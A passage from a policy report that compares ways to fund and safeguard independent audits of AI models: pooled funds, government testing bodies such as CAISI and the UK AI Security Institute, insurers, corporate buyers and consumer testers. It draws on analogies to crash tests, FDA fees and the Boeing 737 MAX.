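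The Meridian Institute, an outside non-profit, first ran the AI Safety Fund, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* promised an advisory committee of independent experts. In June 2025, Meridian announced that it was closing, and the Forum, an industry body created by the developers, took over the fund. A month after that announcement, Koivula and Tlaie cited Meridian's role as a precedent for independent administration. To avoid the same outcome, a larger pool that pays for audits would need to arrange a successor administrator in advance, and its rules should bar contributors from taking over.

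### Free riders, antitrust and control of the board

If the pool is voluntary, a developer can stay out and still benefit from the public trust that other companies' audits create. Some probably would, since Meta has already refused to sign the European code of practice. In the example above, the fund would lose 30% of its income if Amazon declined to join. A member might also leave after a harsh report, and that could bring back the pressure the pool was supposed to remove, this time on the administrator as well as the auditor.

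Long commitments help, but a compulsory levy would help more. Congress set a precedent when it imposed a levy on listed companies to fund the body that oversees their auditors. However, a US levy would be hard to collect from a Chinese developer whose models anyone can download.

A compulsory levy would also ease concerns about antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. Developers could look like a buyers' cartel if they jointly set auditors' fees, or like they were organising a boycott if they jointly dropped a strict auditor. To address this, Koivula and Tlaie propose an independent non-profit administrator that takes advice from industry and civil society. The administrator would also have to keep each developer's results and release plans from the others. If a statute set the levy and named the administrator, the companies would have much less to agree on.

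Contributors could still gain influence through the board, because they know the technology best and even an independent administrator will want their advice. When the AI Safety Fund began, Meridian Institute's *Meridian Partner, Frontier Model Forum, Launches New AI Safety Fund* (2023) said that Meridian would draw on the expertise of the Forum's member companies. That is reasonable for research grants, but a developer that helps decide which auditors are competent can keep out the ones it fears.

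The AI Evaluator Forum says frontier AI companies should not own or govern the organisations that evaluate them from inside. The same rule would make sense for a fund's board. Contributors could advise on security and technical methods without voting on which auditors are eligible, who gets each audit or how much the fund pays.

Even without developers on the board, questions about independence would remain. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that many evaluators belong to one network of people and donors, with close ties to industry and to effective altruism, a movement whose donors have funded much of the work on AI safety. Bak-Coleman cites, for example, a METR board member who was also a founding adviser to Transluce. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that evaluators have faced attacks over their ties to effective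 altruism.

Shared donors don't prove that an evaluator's findings are wrong, and people worried about AI risk have little obvious reason to be lenient with developers. But they might be too harsh, or give too little attention to ordinary harms, such as a model recommending the wrong dose of ibuprofen. A pool could reduce this problem by funding universities, hospitals and commercial laboratories as well as the existing evaluators. It would make the problem worse if its administrator came from the same network and mainly funded evaluators they already knew.

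The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes an institution that would both accredit evaluators and fund them. A single institution would be simpler to run than two, but an evaluator that fell out with it could lose its accreditation and its income together. Separate bodies, or at least an independent appeal, would reduce that threat.

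### Assignment by lot or by need

A lottery is hard to manipulate, but it can assign a biosecurity team to test how a chatbot talks to children. An administrator who chooses auditors based on what each audit needs can avoid such mismatches, but developers can lobby the administrator.

The usual compromise is to draw lots among auditors with the right skills. Gujarat's plants were fairly similar, so the researchers had to adjust only for capacity, assigning more plants to audit firms with more certified teams. An AI fund would need separate lists of auditors for subjects such as medical advice, cybersecurity and sabotage by models. It would also need fees that vary by type of audit, since a flat rate that covers three weeks of testing a model with dosing questions wouldn't cover a year of work inside a company.

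Separate lists soon become very short. Bak-Coleman counts twelve organisations in the AI Evaluator Forum. If only four could assess biological risks, and of those four one advised the developer and another was busy, the administrator would have to draw from the remaining two. The developer could easily court both in advance, for example by offering them research contracts on other subjects.

For specialised audits, then, the administrator may as well choose the best team openly and publish the reasons. The lottery can be more useful for choosing who checks that team's work. Repeating a sample of the tests takes less knowledge of the company than planning the whole audit, so more organisations could do it. The first team also wouldn't know in advance which one would check its results. For the ibuprofen audit, a university pharmacy department could repeat 200 of the thousand questions, or 20%,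 the same share that the engineering colleges rechecked in Gujarat.

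## Government testing bodies and public money

A government can make every developer contribute to the cost of audits, which a voluntary pool can't do. It can also test models itself. In the ibuprofen case, government scientists could ask the chatbot the dosing questions, or officials could pay a university pharmacy department to do it. Either way, the government could use tax money or bill the developer.

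So far, governments have mostly tested frontier models with their own staff at public expense.

### Britain, the United States and the European Union

| | UK AI Security Institute | US CAISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Roughly $80–90 million a year | About $15 million in 2026, including a loan | Comes from the European Commission |
| Staff | More than three times CAISI's | Small, with no permanent director in November 2026 | More than 125 in 2025, across all its work |
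| Power to demand access | None | None | Yes, since August 2026 |
| Published tests of named models | Some, often in the developer's own documents | Recently, Chinese models | The law doesn't require any |

The AI Security Institute describes itself as a research organisation within a British government department. It tests leading models before release, but only if developers agree, so Anthropic could decline to submit its latest model in September. The institute's budget is large for the field. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts the annual allocation of the US centre, CAISI, at $10 million, about an eighth of the British figure. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* also counts a $10 million loan spread over two years, and still puts the British institute's funding at almost six times CAISI's.

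The British institute's results often reach the public through the developers. According to Transformer, the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities found by the institute and none found by CAISI. That is good evidence that the institute's testing is useful. But the developers write these documents, so readers can't be sure they include everything the institute found.

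CAISI used to publish more about American models. In late 2024, it and the British institute released joint reports on their tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. In June 2026, Trump administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

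CAISI has continued to publish some research, although ABC News reported that it had stopped. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI's 21-page report on a Chinese model, came out in July, a month after the reported pause. NIST, the centre's parent body, also lists work on two more Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. Anyone can download GLM-5.2, so CAISI needed nobody's permission to test it. Representative Ro Khanna (2026) complained, however, that CAISI's latest evaluations of Chinese models no longer covered propaganda and censorship, although the administration, in its own AI plan, had told the centre to study them.

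The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission and enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents from a developer, evaluate a model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so. It can fine a developer that refuses access and, if necessary, have a dangerous model withdrawn from the European market. The Act doesn't require the Commission to publish these evaluations, and many of the office's staff do other work, such as promoting AI research. It is too early to know how firmly the Commission will use these new powers.

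### The unpublished American framework

The American government has chosen a voluntary and largely secret approach. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026, invites developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. The order rules out mandatory licensing, but the legal news site Mondaq suggests that companies may feel they have to take part, because refusing could damage their reputation or attract scrutiny from security officials.

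The administration completed the detailed framework in August and kept it private. Sources told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either. It excludes open models. Officials from several offices take part in each review, and detailed logs record who has used the model. According to a later Axios *Scoop* (2026), even the companies consulted on the framework were relying largely on memory for its contents.

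The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it. If the agency's test is flawed, no outside expert can notice.

On 9 September, 28 organisations led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology asked President Trump to publish the framework. The signatories ranged from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the progressive Public Citizen. They accepted that the government might have to withhold parts of it, but pointed out that the government could use the process to restrict the public's access to a model. They also argued that rules known only to the largest companies disadvantage smaller and open-source developers, and that Congress needs to see the rules before it writes its own.

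In September, the White House reached an agreement with the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project, which had sued under the Freedom of Information Act. The White House then declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

### Why a confidential test isn't a public audit

Publishing the framework would reveal the rules but not how any model performed. Suppose the NSA tests a chatbot and the developer then announces that the government has reviewed it. A hospital thinking of buying the chatbot can't tell whether it did well or did badly and went on sale anyway, or whether the developer has changed it since the test. And because the classified test concerns cyberattacks, it may not have included any questions about drugs such as ibuprofen.

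Confidential testing still has value. If officials discover that a model can break into hospital computers, the developer can strengthen its safeguards before criminals get access. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that such detailed tests could also guide attackers, so some secrecy may be unavoidable.

A government can withhold dangerous details and still publish a conclusion. CAISI and the British institute did this for Kimi K3 in July, when they reported that its safeguards had not prevented it from attempting cyberattacks in their tests. They could publish a similar finding about an American model, along with the version tested and the date. Senator Ted Budd (2026), a Republican, has asked the White House to let CAISI publish as much of its research as possible, partly because other researchers learn from it.

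### Public money for outside testers

A government that lacks expertise, or doesn't trust itself to publish bad news, can pay someone else to test AI models. In September 2025, Britain announced an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund. According to the OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026), the money is for research, pilot projects and prototypes of new ways to check AI systems, focusing on eight sectors of the economy. The entry, last updated in July 2026, names no project the fund has financed.

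The £11 million fund would cover roughly 14 AAL-2 audits at $1 million each. But its purpose is to develop new methods, so it may never pay for a routine audit of a named model. The AI Security Institute's own grants, worth more than £15 million, also support research.

The Federation of American Scientists goes further, proposing that the US Department of Defense designate federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centres have secure facilities and already work with the agencies involved. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they depend on the government for money rather than on AI developers. That could be a problem if officials want an American model to look safer than a Chinese one. Federal agencies would also keep the final decision, and using a research centre doesn't guarantee that the public would see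 its findings.

The contract would need to give the assessor a right to publish, because otherwise the government could suppress an unwelcome report as easily as a developer could.

### Crash-test ratings

The US road safety regulator has published crash-test results for new cars since 1979. It chose to run its frontal test at 35 miles per hour, which involves about 36% more energy than the 30 miles per hour at which the legal standard required cars to pass. The regulator buys the cars from ordinary dealers and pays laboratories to test them, so manufacturers don't choose the tester or supply a specially prepared car.

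Since 1993, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has summarised its crash-test results as a rating of one to five stars, which buyers now see on a new car's window sticker. A manufacturer can't hide a poor rating, so it has a reason to improve the next model even if the current one is legal to sell.

A government laboratory could test the ibuprofen claim in much the same way. It could cheaply open ordinary accounts, ask the chatbot the dosing questions and publish the result. This method wouldn't work for a claim about how the company uses a model internally, because an outside tester can't see that use through an ordinary account.

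The programme has been much better at staying independent and publishing results than at updating its tests quickly. By the mid-2000s, nearly every car it rated had four or five stars, so buyers could learn little from the ratings. The regulator did not introduce a tougher system until the 2011 model year. AI tests stop being useful sooner than that, and a chatbot, unlike a car, can change after it is sold, so its rating would need an expiry date.

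### Fees for drug reviews

Drug companies pay the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review their products. Congress introduced these fees in 1992, when reviews often took more than two years. The FDA used the money to hire reviewers and agreed to meet deadlines. It now aims to complete 90% of standard reviews within ten months of accepting an application. In the 2026 fiscal year, companies paid about $4.7 million for each application that included clinical data. Fees cover about two-thirds of the agency's spending on human drugs.

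If CAISI charged AI developers at that rate, ten fees a year would bring in $47 million, about three times its current funding. In Britain, the Tony Blair Institute's joint position paper *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) also says there is a strong case for exploring industry contributions to the cost of safety testing.

The FDA has no rival in the United States, so a drug company can't punish a strict reviewer by taking its application elsewhere. That makes the fee much safer than payment to an auditor the developer has chosen. But the agency as a whole still relies on the industry's money. Congress has to renew the fees every five years, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates its targets with the companies.

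The deadlines may also do harm. In 2008, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have subsequent safety problems than drugs approved at other times. The FDA disputed their data. Even so, a fee for AI testing should probably pay for a thorough test without guaranteeing a result by the developer's launch date.

The fees alone did not make the process open. The FDA publishes its reviews of many drugs it has approved, but for decades it generally kept its rejection letters confidential, and companies could describe them as they liked. It began publishing large numbers of these letters in 2025. A law that charges AI developers for tests should require from the start that failures be made public too.

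### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in October 2018 and one in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had the legal power to refuse to certify the Boeing 737 MAX. But it had long delegated part of its work to manufacturers' employees, who know the designs well and can save it a lot of time. By November 2016, it had delegated 79 of the aircraft's 87 certification plans to Boeing. About 45 FAA staff oversaw a Boeing unit of some 1,500 people.

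Boeing made MCAS, the 737 MAX's flight-control software, more powerful during development, and key FAA officials didn't know. The company also left the software out of the pilots' manual. Some Boeing employees did certification work for the FAA. They were supposed to act for the government, but Boeing still paid their salaries and decided their promotions. In an internal survey in 2016, 39% of those who responded reported undue pressure.

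Delegation sped up certification and let the FAA, a small agency, handle a huge amount of work. It also left the FAA dependent on the company to tell it what mattered. In 2020, Congress tightened the rules and gave the FAA a bigger role in approving the company employees who act on its behalf.

AI regulators could easily end up in the same position, since developers have most of the expertise and already test their own models. A regulator could accept those tests and review the paperwork, but it would need staff who can notice when the paperwork omits a change. To check the ibuprofen claim, the regulator should at least rerun some of the developer's questions itself.

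### Political pressure and staff

CAISI's year shows how quickly a government testing body can lose its leaders. In April, the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, after four days, a decision Transformer attributes partly to hostility towards Anthropic, where Burns had worked. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July. In October, the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to a report by The Information cited in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

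Being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money, according to an argument reported by ABC News. But officials who report to the president's advisers will also find it harder to publish a result that embarrasses the president or a company the president favours.

More money would help government testing bodies compete for staff, because AI companies want the same people and can offer them far higher salaries. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American institute that became CAISI, joined Anthropic soon after leaving in 2025. The case for cooling-off periods therefore applies to government testers too, as does the difficulty of recruiting under them.

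Transformer describes one bill in Congress that would write CAISI's role into law and raise its funding to $20 million, and a discussion draft that would authorise $100 million. A permanent legal role would make the centre harder to sideline, but wouldn't protect its reports unless the law also gave it the right to publish them.

The 2024 British paper proposed making the AI Security Institute a legally independent body with limited political control but no regulatory powers, out of concern that such powers would make companies less willing to cooperate. That concern was reasonable while companies were cooperating, but Anthropic's refusal in September shows the weakness of relying on goodwill. A separate regulator could demand access on the institute's behalf, so that the scientists don't have to threaten the companies they work with.

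### What only a state can do

Private auditors can't force a developer to open its records, fine it for lying or stop it from selling a model. The US government used this kind of power in 2026, when it imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable that took the models offline for a time. CAISI seems to have tested the models only days earlier, and Transformer reports that CAISI's evaluations had little influence on the decision. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Senator Warner's office, describes a letter in which five Democratic senators complained about opaque standards and unpredictable oversight. A published test would have let outsiders judge whether the government had a good reason to block the models, though it wouldn't have settled whether to do so.

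Governments also know things that private testers shouldn't, such as how to build certain weapons, so they will have to do some of the most sensitive testing themselves. They have no such advantage in checking what a model says about ordinary matters, such as ibuprofen doses. For those, a government could require access and collect the fees, but leave the testing and publication to people it can't dismiss for an awkward result.

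The European Commission can already appoint independent experts to examine a model. If it also promised in advance to publish their conclusions, with only genuine secrets removed, these examinations could serve as public audits without a new law.

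## Insurers and corporate buyers

An insurer that covers the developer's liability has a financial reason to want an honest audit, even if the developer would prefer a lenient one. If the auditor misses the ibuprofen overdoses, the insurer has to pay the injured families.

An insurer could choose the auditor, add the fee to the premium, and refuse cover unless the developer gives the auditor access. The developer would still pay for the audit, but it couldn't drop the auditor without finding another insurer. A false report would also cost the insurer money, even if nobody exposed it, because the insurer would still have to pay the claims.

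Businesses that buy AI models want to know whether the models work, and a big customer can insist on an audit before signing a contract. But an insurer or a buyer can learn all it needs to know from a private report, so neither has an obvious reason to publish the results.

### When an audit pays for itself

Suppose an insurer covers harm from the chatbot's dosing advice and expects 20 claims a year of $500,000 each, or $10 million in total. The insurer pays $1 million for an audit, the developer fixes the faults it finds, and the number of claims halves. The insurer now expects to spend $5 million on claims and $1 million on the audit. Leaving aside overheads and profit, it can cut the premium from $10 million to $6 million and be no worse off.

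More generally, an audit pays for itself when

*(n₀ − n₁) × L > C*

Here *n₀* is the number of claims the insurer expects each year without the audit, *n₁* is the number with it, *L* is what the insurer pays per claim, and *C* is the cost of the audit. An insurer never pays more than the policy's limit, so it saves nothing by preventing losses above that limit. In the last two rows of the table, a $100 billion disaster has a one-in-1,000 chance of happening each year, and the audit halves that chance.

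| Invented case | Average harm prevented per year | Average saving to the insurer per year | Worth $1 million to the insurer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dosing errors, all within the policy's limit | $5 million | $5 million | Yes |
| Disaster, $50 million limit | $50 million | $25,000 | No |
| Disaster, $300 million limit | $50 million | $150,000 | No |

So the insurer would turn down an audit that was worth 50 times its cost to everyone else.

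Insurers also need more money available when losses can arrive together. Suppose 1,000 businesses each have a 1% chance per year of a $1 million claim. If the claims are independent, their insurer pays about $10 million in a typical year and very rarely more than $20 million. If they all come from one fault in a shared model, it pays nothing in most years and $1 billion in a bad one. The average is the same, but the insurer needs to have $1 billion available. This is a realistic worry because a few companies supply most of the models in use. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments.

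Insurers usually predict claims from past claims, which works badly for a technology that changes every few months. Trout and colleagues want insurers to base prices on regular tests and red teaming instead, and to charge less when a company gives testers deeper access. A company could still refuse access, but it would pay more for insurance. The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells both testing and insurance, though the other authors include people from large insurers and AVERI.

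### Boilers, electrical goods and cars

In 1865, a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery and killed one person. A qualified technician could have spotted the fault, according to Tech Policy Press, but regular inspections weren't yet common. More than 20 business owners then founded an association to inspect and insure boilers, which became the first of Germany's TÜV inspection bodies.

The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company opened in Connecticut in 1866 and sold inspection and insurance together. It shared its reports on individual boilers only with their owners, but its magazine, *The Locomotive*, listed boiler explosions around the country and discussed their causes. Explosions later became much rarer, but it's hard to say how many lives the insurers saved, because states also adopted compulsory safety codes and manufacturers built better boilers.

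Electricity was the next new hazard, and in 1894 fire insurers backed the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which tests products and certifies those that meet its standards. Manufacturers now pay for the tests. Gabriel Weil, who wrote the AI Frontiers essay on compulsory insurance, thinks this arrangement still works because the people who buy an appliance are usually the ones it might hurt, so they want it to be safe. That isn't true when an AI model attacks the computers of a company that never bought it.

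Trout and colleagues argue that such standards save lives, citing a device that cuts the power when it detects dangerous sparking. UL introduced a standard for the device in 1996, and the US electrical code required the device from 1999. Home fires involving electrical failure fell 27%, from over 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019. But wiring and appliances also changed over those 23 years, so the figures don't show how much of the drop was due to UL.

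The evidence is better for cars. American motor insurers jointly fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), founded in 1959, which runs crash tests separately from the government and publishes the ratings free. In a 2011 study of real crashes, the institute found that when another vehicle hit the driver's side, drivers of cars rated "good" in its side-impact test were 70% less likely to die than drivers of cars rated "poor". The study allowed for the driver's age and sex and the car's type and weight. Although the institute was evaluating its own test, and the better cars may have been safer in other ways too, the difference is large.

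Manufacturers also learned to design for the test. In 2012, the IIHS introduced a test in which only the front corner on the driver's side hits a barrier, and manufacturers strengthened their cars to pass it. In 2016, the institute ran the same test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had earned good ratings on the driver's side. Only one did well enough for a good rating. AI developers could similarly design their models to do well on a published set of dosing questions.

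| Programme | Who pays | What it publishes | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| German boiler association | Boiler owners | Mainly private inspection reports | No clear measure of its separate effect |
| Hartford Steam Boiler | Boiler owners, through premiums | Lists of explosions, but not reports on individual boilers | Explosions fell, but other safety measures spread too |
| UL | Insurers at first, now manufacturers | Lists of certified products, but not full test reports | Electrical fires fell, for several possible reasons |
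| IIHS | Motor insurers, jointly | Ratings for named models | Much lower risk of death in better-rated cars |

Cyber insurance is a less encouraging precedent. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who make the sceptical case in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), have also studied that market. They found that insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, enforced their security requirements inconsistently, and reimbursed ransom payments, which arguably financed more attacks. Insurers can profit this way as long as premiums cover the claims, so a financial stake doesn't guarantee careful inspection.

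### Insurers are excluding AI risks

Insurers have a reason to pay for AI audits only if they cover AI losses. Most existing business policies don't mention AI, so they may cover these losses by default. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* reports AIUC's finding that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI comes from this "silent" cover. It adds that some people in the industry call AIUC's warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new products.

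Many insurers now want the option to remove this cover. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that more than 60 insurance groups have applied to US states to use AI exclusions. It cites The Information's finding in April that state commissioners had approved over 80% of such requests. Most of the filings use three standard templates that became available in January 2026. The company behind the templates confirmed in July that it was also working on templates for AI agents.

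The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Under that wording, a business could lose cover merely because someone suing it alleged that it used AI. But an insurer with approval for an exclusion may not use it. AIG obtained the option and said it had no current plans to use it. The 80% figure therefore shows what insurers are permitted to do, not how many businesses have lost cover.

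Insurance for AI risks already had wide gaps before the templates took effect. The Geneva Association (2025), an insurers' think tank, compared 14 kinds of AI risk with eight common types of business insurance. CSIS counted cover in only 13 of the 112 combinations and limited cover in another nine. Some ordinary policies still covered bodily injury, so a family harmed by bad ibuprofen advice might have been able to claim against one, but an exclusion could now prevent that.

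Some insurers, however, are offering AI cover. In September, CFC added explicit AI cover to its intellectual property policy, the latest step in a rollout it announced in June (Recamara, 2026, *CFC adds affirmative AI cover to its IP policy*). Google Cloud customers can get AI cover through a partnership with Beazley, Chubb and Munich Re, though Insurance Business' *AI must be blocked until independently audited, says Anthropic chief* describes such arrangements as exceptions. The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey expect a dedicated AI insurance market to develop, as one did for cyber risks, and consider the fears about AI exaggerated or unwarranted.

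Specialist policies are still small. According to CSIS, they cover at most $25 million to $50 million per customer. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. Anthropic agreed to pay five times as much, $1.5 billion, to settle one copyright case.

### AIUC's standard and policies

AIUC combines an audit with insurance. It writes AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, and a company that meets it can buy up to $50 million of cover. AIUC updates the standard and retests certified agents every quarter, and an outside firm carries out an annual audit. The voice-AI company ElevenLabs became a policyholder in February 2026.

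The standard covers products that businesses build on AI models and has no controls for the companies that supply those models. A pharmacy could therefore get a certificate for an agent that answers customers' questions about ibuprofen, but the certification wouldn't be an audit of the model behind it.

AIUC also does several jobs that other industries usually separate. Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, reports in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the company writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. The customer picks an accredited auditor, which collects evidence and writes the report. The customer also decides which agent to submit, and has wide discretion because the standard doesn't define "agent".

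According to Schellman, the first auditor AIUC accredited, AIUC helps the customer fix any gaps before testing. AIUC may therefore test safeguards it helped to design, the kind of conflict of interest that Schellman's chief executive, Avani Desai, has warned about elsewhere. Schellman says it acts only as an assessor and doesn't advise.

AIUC's founders answer that the company would bear losses on certified agents directly. That gives it an incentive to certify carefully, but the strength of the incentive depends on how much of each claim AIUC pays itself rather than passing on to other insurers. If it earned most of its money from certification and kept little of the risk, its incentives would be closer to those of a credit rating agency than those of a fire insurer.

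### The proposal for compulsory insurance

Under Weil's proposal, the government would set the minimum liability cover for each frontier developer and check that insurers could pay claims. Insurers would judge which models were safe, using their own specialists or an outside firm, so the government wouldn't have to. The developer would remain liable for harm, unlike under a liability shield.

A policy would cover the developer's whole company for a year, and the insurer would reassess the price after a major change, such as a large new training run or a decision to let anyone download a model. The insurer would track smaller updates through its routine monitoring. It would charge more if the developer wouldn't let it see enough to judge the risk.

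Using insurers to support audits depends on courts holding developers responsible for the harm their models cause. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, warn that insurance probably won't work without liability. If people harmed by a model can't win damages from its developer, the insurer has no claims to pay and no reason to care whether the model is safe.

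CSIS defends the rival plan, in which governments license private verifiers, and argues that insurers could rely on those verifiers while still risking their own money. Fathom, which promotes licensing, funded the paper, but the two plans still seem compatible. An insurer could start from a developer's certificate and pay for its own checks where the certificate looked weak.

Developers could still look for an insurer that asked few questions. Weil answers that a lax insurer would lose money on claims. That should deter lax insurance for wrong doses, which would produce claims every year, but not for a disaster so rare that the insurer could collect premiums for decades before it happened. Weil accepts this and would keep public oversight of extreme risks. Insurers would also have to disclose their risk assessments and would be liable for false ones.

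Insurers can sometimes judge rare risks well. In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026), Cristian Trout notes that nuclear insurers in the 1970s expected about one serious incident per 400 years of reactor operation. They were roughly right, while a government report had estimated one per 20,000 years. But even an insurer that gets the odds right may not have enough money to cover the loss. If a law required $5 billion of cover and insurers would sell only $300 million, developers would have to stop work or legislators would have to lower the requirement.

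Trout suggests that developers form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. Each developer would help pay for its rivals' accidents, so each would want its rivals' audits to be honest. US nuclear operators already share the cost of large accidents in a similar way. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes catastrophe bonds, whose investors receive regular payments but can lose their money if a specified disaster happens. A mutual seems more useful for audits because it would have a lasting reason to inspect its members. However, developers would also own the body that hired the auditors.

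### What corporate buyers can demand

Miles Brundage told Fortune that large businesses might demand audits before buying AI models, and that investors might too. Buyers have good reason to demand audits because they carry much of the risk. OpenAI's standard business terms generally limit what it owes a customer to the previous 12 months' fees. A hospital that paid $200,000 a year for OpenAI's chatbot could usually recover no more than that from OpenAI, even if lawsuits from patients cost the hospital far more.

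Few buyers have enough bargaining power to insist on audits. CSIS reports that even large companies accept terms from AI developers that they would refuse from other suppliers, because they have so few developers to choose from. Partnership on AI's *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance* finds that demand for independent checks is lower than their value would justify.

Procurement rules can combine many buyers' demands into one. The US government's FedRAMP programme, for example, sets common security requirements for the cloud services that federal agencies use. The supplier typically pays an accredited assessor. The public can see which services are authorised, but the detailed security documents go to the agencies. A similar rule for chatbots could require a recent audit before any public hospital bought one.

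SOC 2 reports show that private buyers can get suppliers to undergo audits without a law requiring them. In a SOC 2 audit, an accountant examines how a company protects its customers' data. Many large businesses ask software suppliers for a SOC 2 report before they buy, so a supplier without one can lose sales. AIUC's co-founder Rune Kvist compares AIUC-1 to SOC 2, according to Fortune (2025).

The supplier chooses and pays the accountant. It also influences the scope, as METR's *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* (2025) shows. METR, the audited organisation, was responsible for selecting the criteria and describing its own controls, and the auditor gave an opinion on that description and on the controls' design. A Type 1 report covers the design of controls at one date, while a Type 2 report also tests whether they worked over a period of months.

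METR published its report, which is unusual. Suppliers normally show SOC 2 reports only to customers and prospective customers, often under a confidentiality agreement. Accountants also offer a public version called SOC 3, but it leaves out the detailed tests and results.

Restricted circulation makes it harder for outsiders to notice a weak report, and many buyers only check that one exists. Zeltser warns that auditors compete for repeat business and that promises of "fast and easy" audits have threatened the credibility of SOC reports. A company can also hold a certificate that customers demand and still have serious weaknesses. The retailer Target passed an audit against the payment-card industry's security standard in September 2013, and within months criminals had stolen data on about 40 million of its customers' cards. Anyone who relied on the certificate alone would have been badly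 misled, though the breach doesn't prove that the audit was false, since systems change and a company can meet a standard and still be vulnerable.

### What would make insurers and buyers publish

A developer's insurer, like the developer, has good reason to keep an audit private so that nobody can use it in court. Trout describes cyber insurers who supplied lawyers to stop outside investigators from sharing their findings, even with the company that had been attacked. This lowered the risk of losing a lawsuit but made it harder for the company to learn from the attack. Laws requiring companies to disclose breaches helped by making problems harder to hide and prevention more worthwhile.

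Motor insurers publish crash ratings because they gain when drivers choose safer cars. The closest equivalents for AI are the insurers of hospitals, pharmacies and other businesses that use the models. If these insurers jointly paid for dosing tests of chatbots and published the results, their customers could choose the safest one and claims would fall. Trout and colleagues recommend an industry research body modelled partly on the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS).

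But they also recommend that insurers exclude losses caused by failures of the underlying model for now, because so many customers could claim at once. An insurer with that exclusion wouldn't pay for an overdose caused by the model, so it would have little reason to test the model's advice. Insurers would probably have to cover at least some of this risk before they had a reason to pay for public ratings.

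Buyers could start sooner by making publication of audit results a condition of their contracts. A public health service could require a public summary of each audit that gave the model version, the date, the questions covered, the number of overdoses found in the model's answers and any limits on the auditor's access. Publishing the summary would add little to the cost of the audit and would let a pharmacy too small to negotiate with OpenAI read the same results.

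If legislators make insurance compulsory, they could attach the same condition to it. Weil's disclosure duty is a start, but an insurer might satisfy it by sending a confidential file to a regulator. Legislators could instead count a policy towards the required cover only if the insurer publishes a summary of the audit on which it was based.

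## Charities, subscribers and universities

Anyone who can pay for an ordinary account can test a chatbot. A consumer charity or a university pharmacy department can ask the dosing questions and publish the answers without waiting for a law, a levy or an insurer. The tester appoints itself, its readers or donors pay for the work, and the developer has no say over publication. But the developer can close an account it suspects is being used for testing, and no official body penalises the tester for careless work.

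### What an ordinary account can show

A tester with an ordinary account gets the same product as a parent, including any instructions and filters the developer has added. The tester can also put the same questions to rival chatbots in the same week. Parents can't learn which chatbot gives the safest answers about ibuprofen from an audit that one developer commissions of its own chatbot.

The quickest way to ask thousands of questions is through the paid interface that software companies use. But a model reached that way may lack the app's standing instructions, search and memory, so its answers may differ from the app's. Testing the app directly would be slower, because the apps' terms usually forbid automated questioning. A tester could send most questions through the paid interface, then type a few hundred into the app by hand to see whether the results match.

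In November 2025, the British consumer organisation Which? published a test of this kind, with 40 questions put to six AI tools. One question wrongly assumed that savers could put £25,000 a year into a tax-free account, when the limit was £20,000, and neither ChatGPT nor Microsoft's Copilot corrected the error. Perplexity scored 71% overall, ChatGPT 64% and Meta AI 55%. If Which? had marked each answer right or wrong, the gap between Perplexity and ChatGPT would amount to about three questions. The individual mistakes are useful to know about, but 40 questions are too few to rank products with such similar scores.

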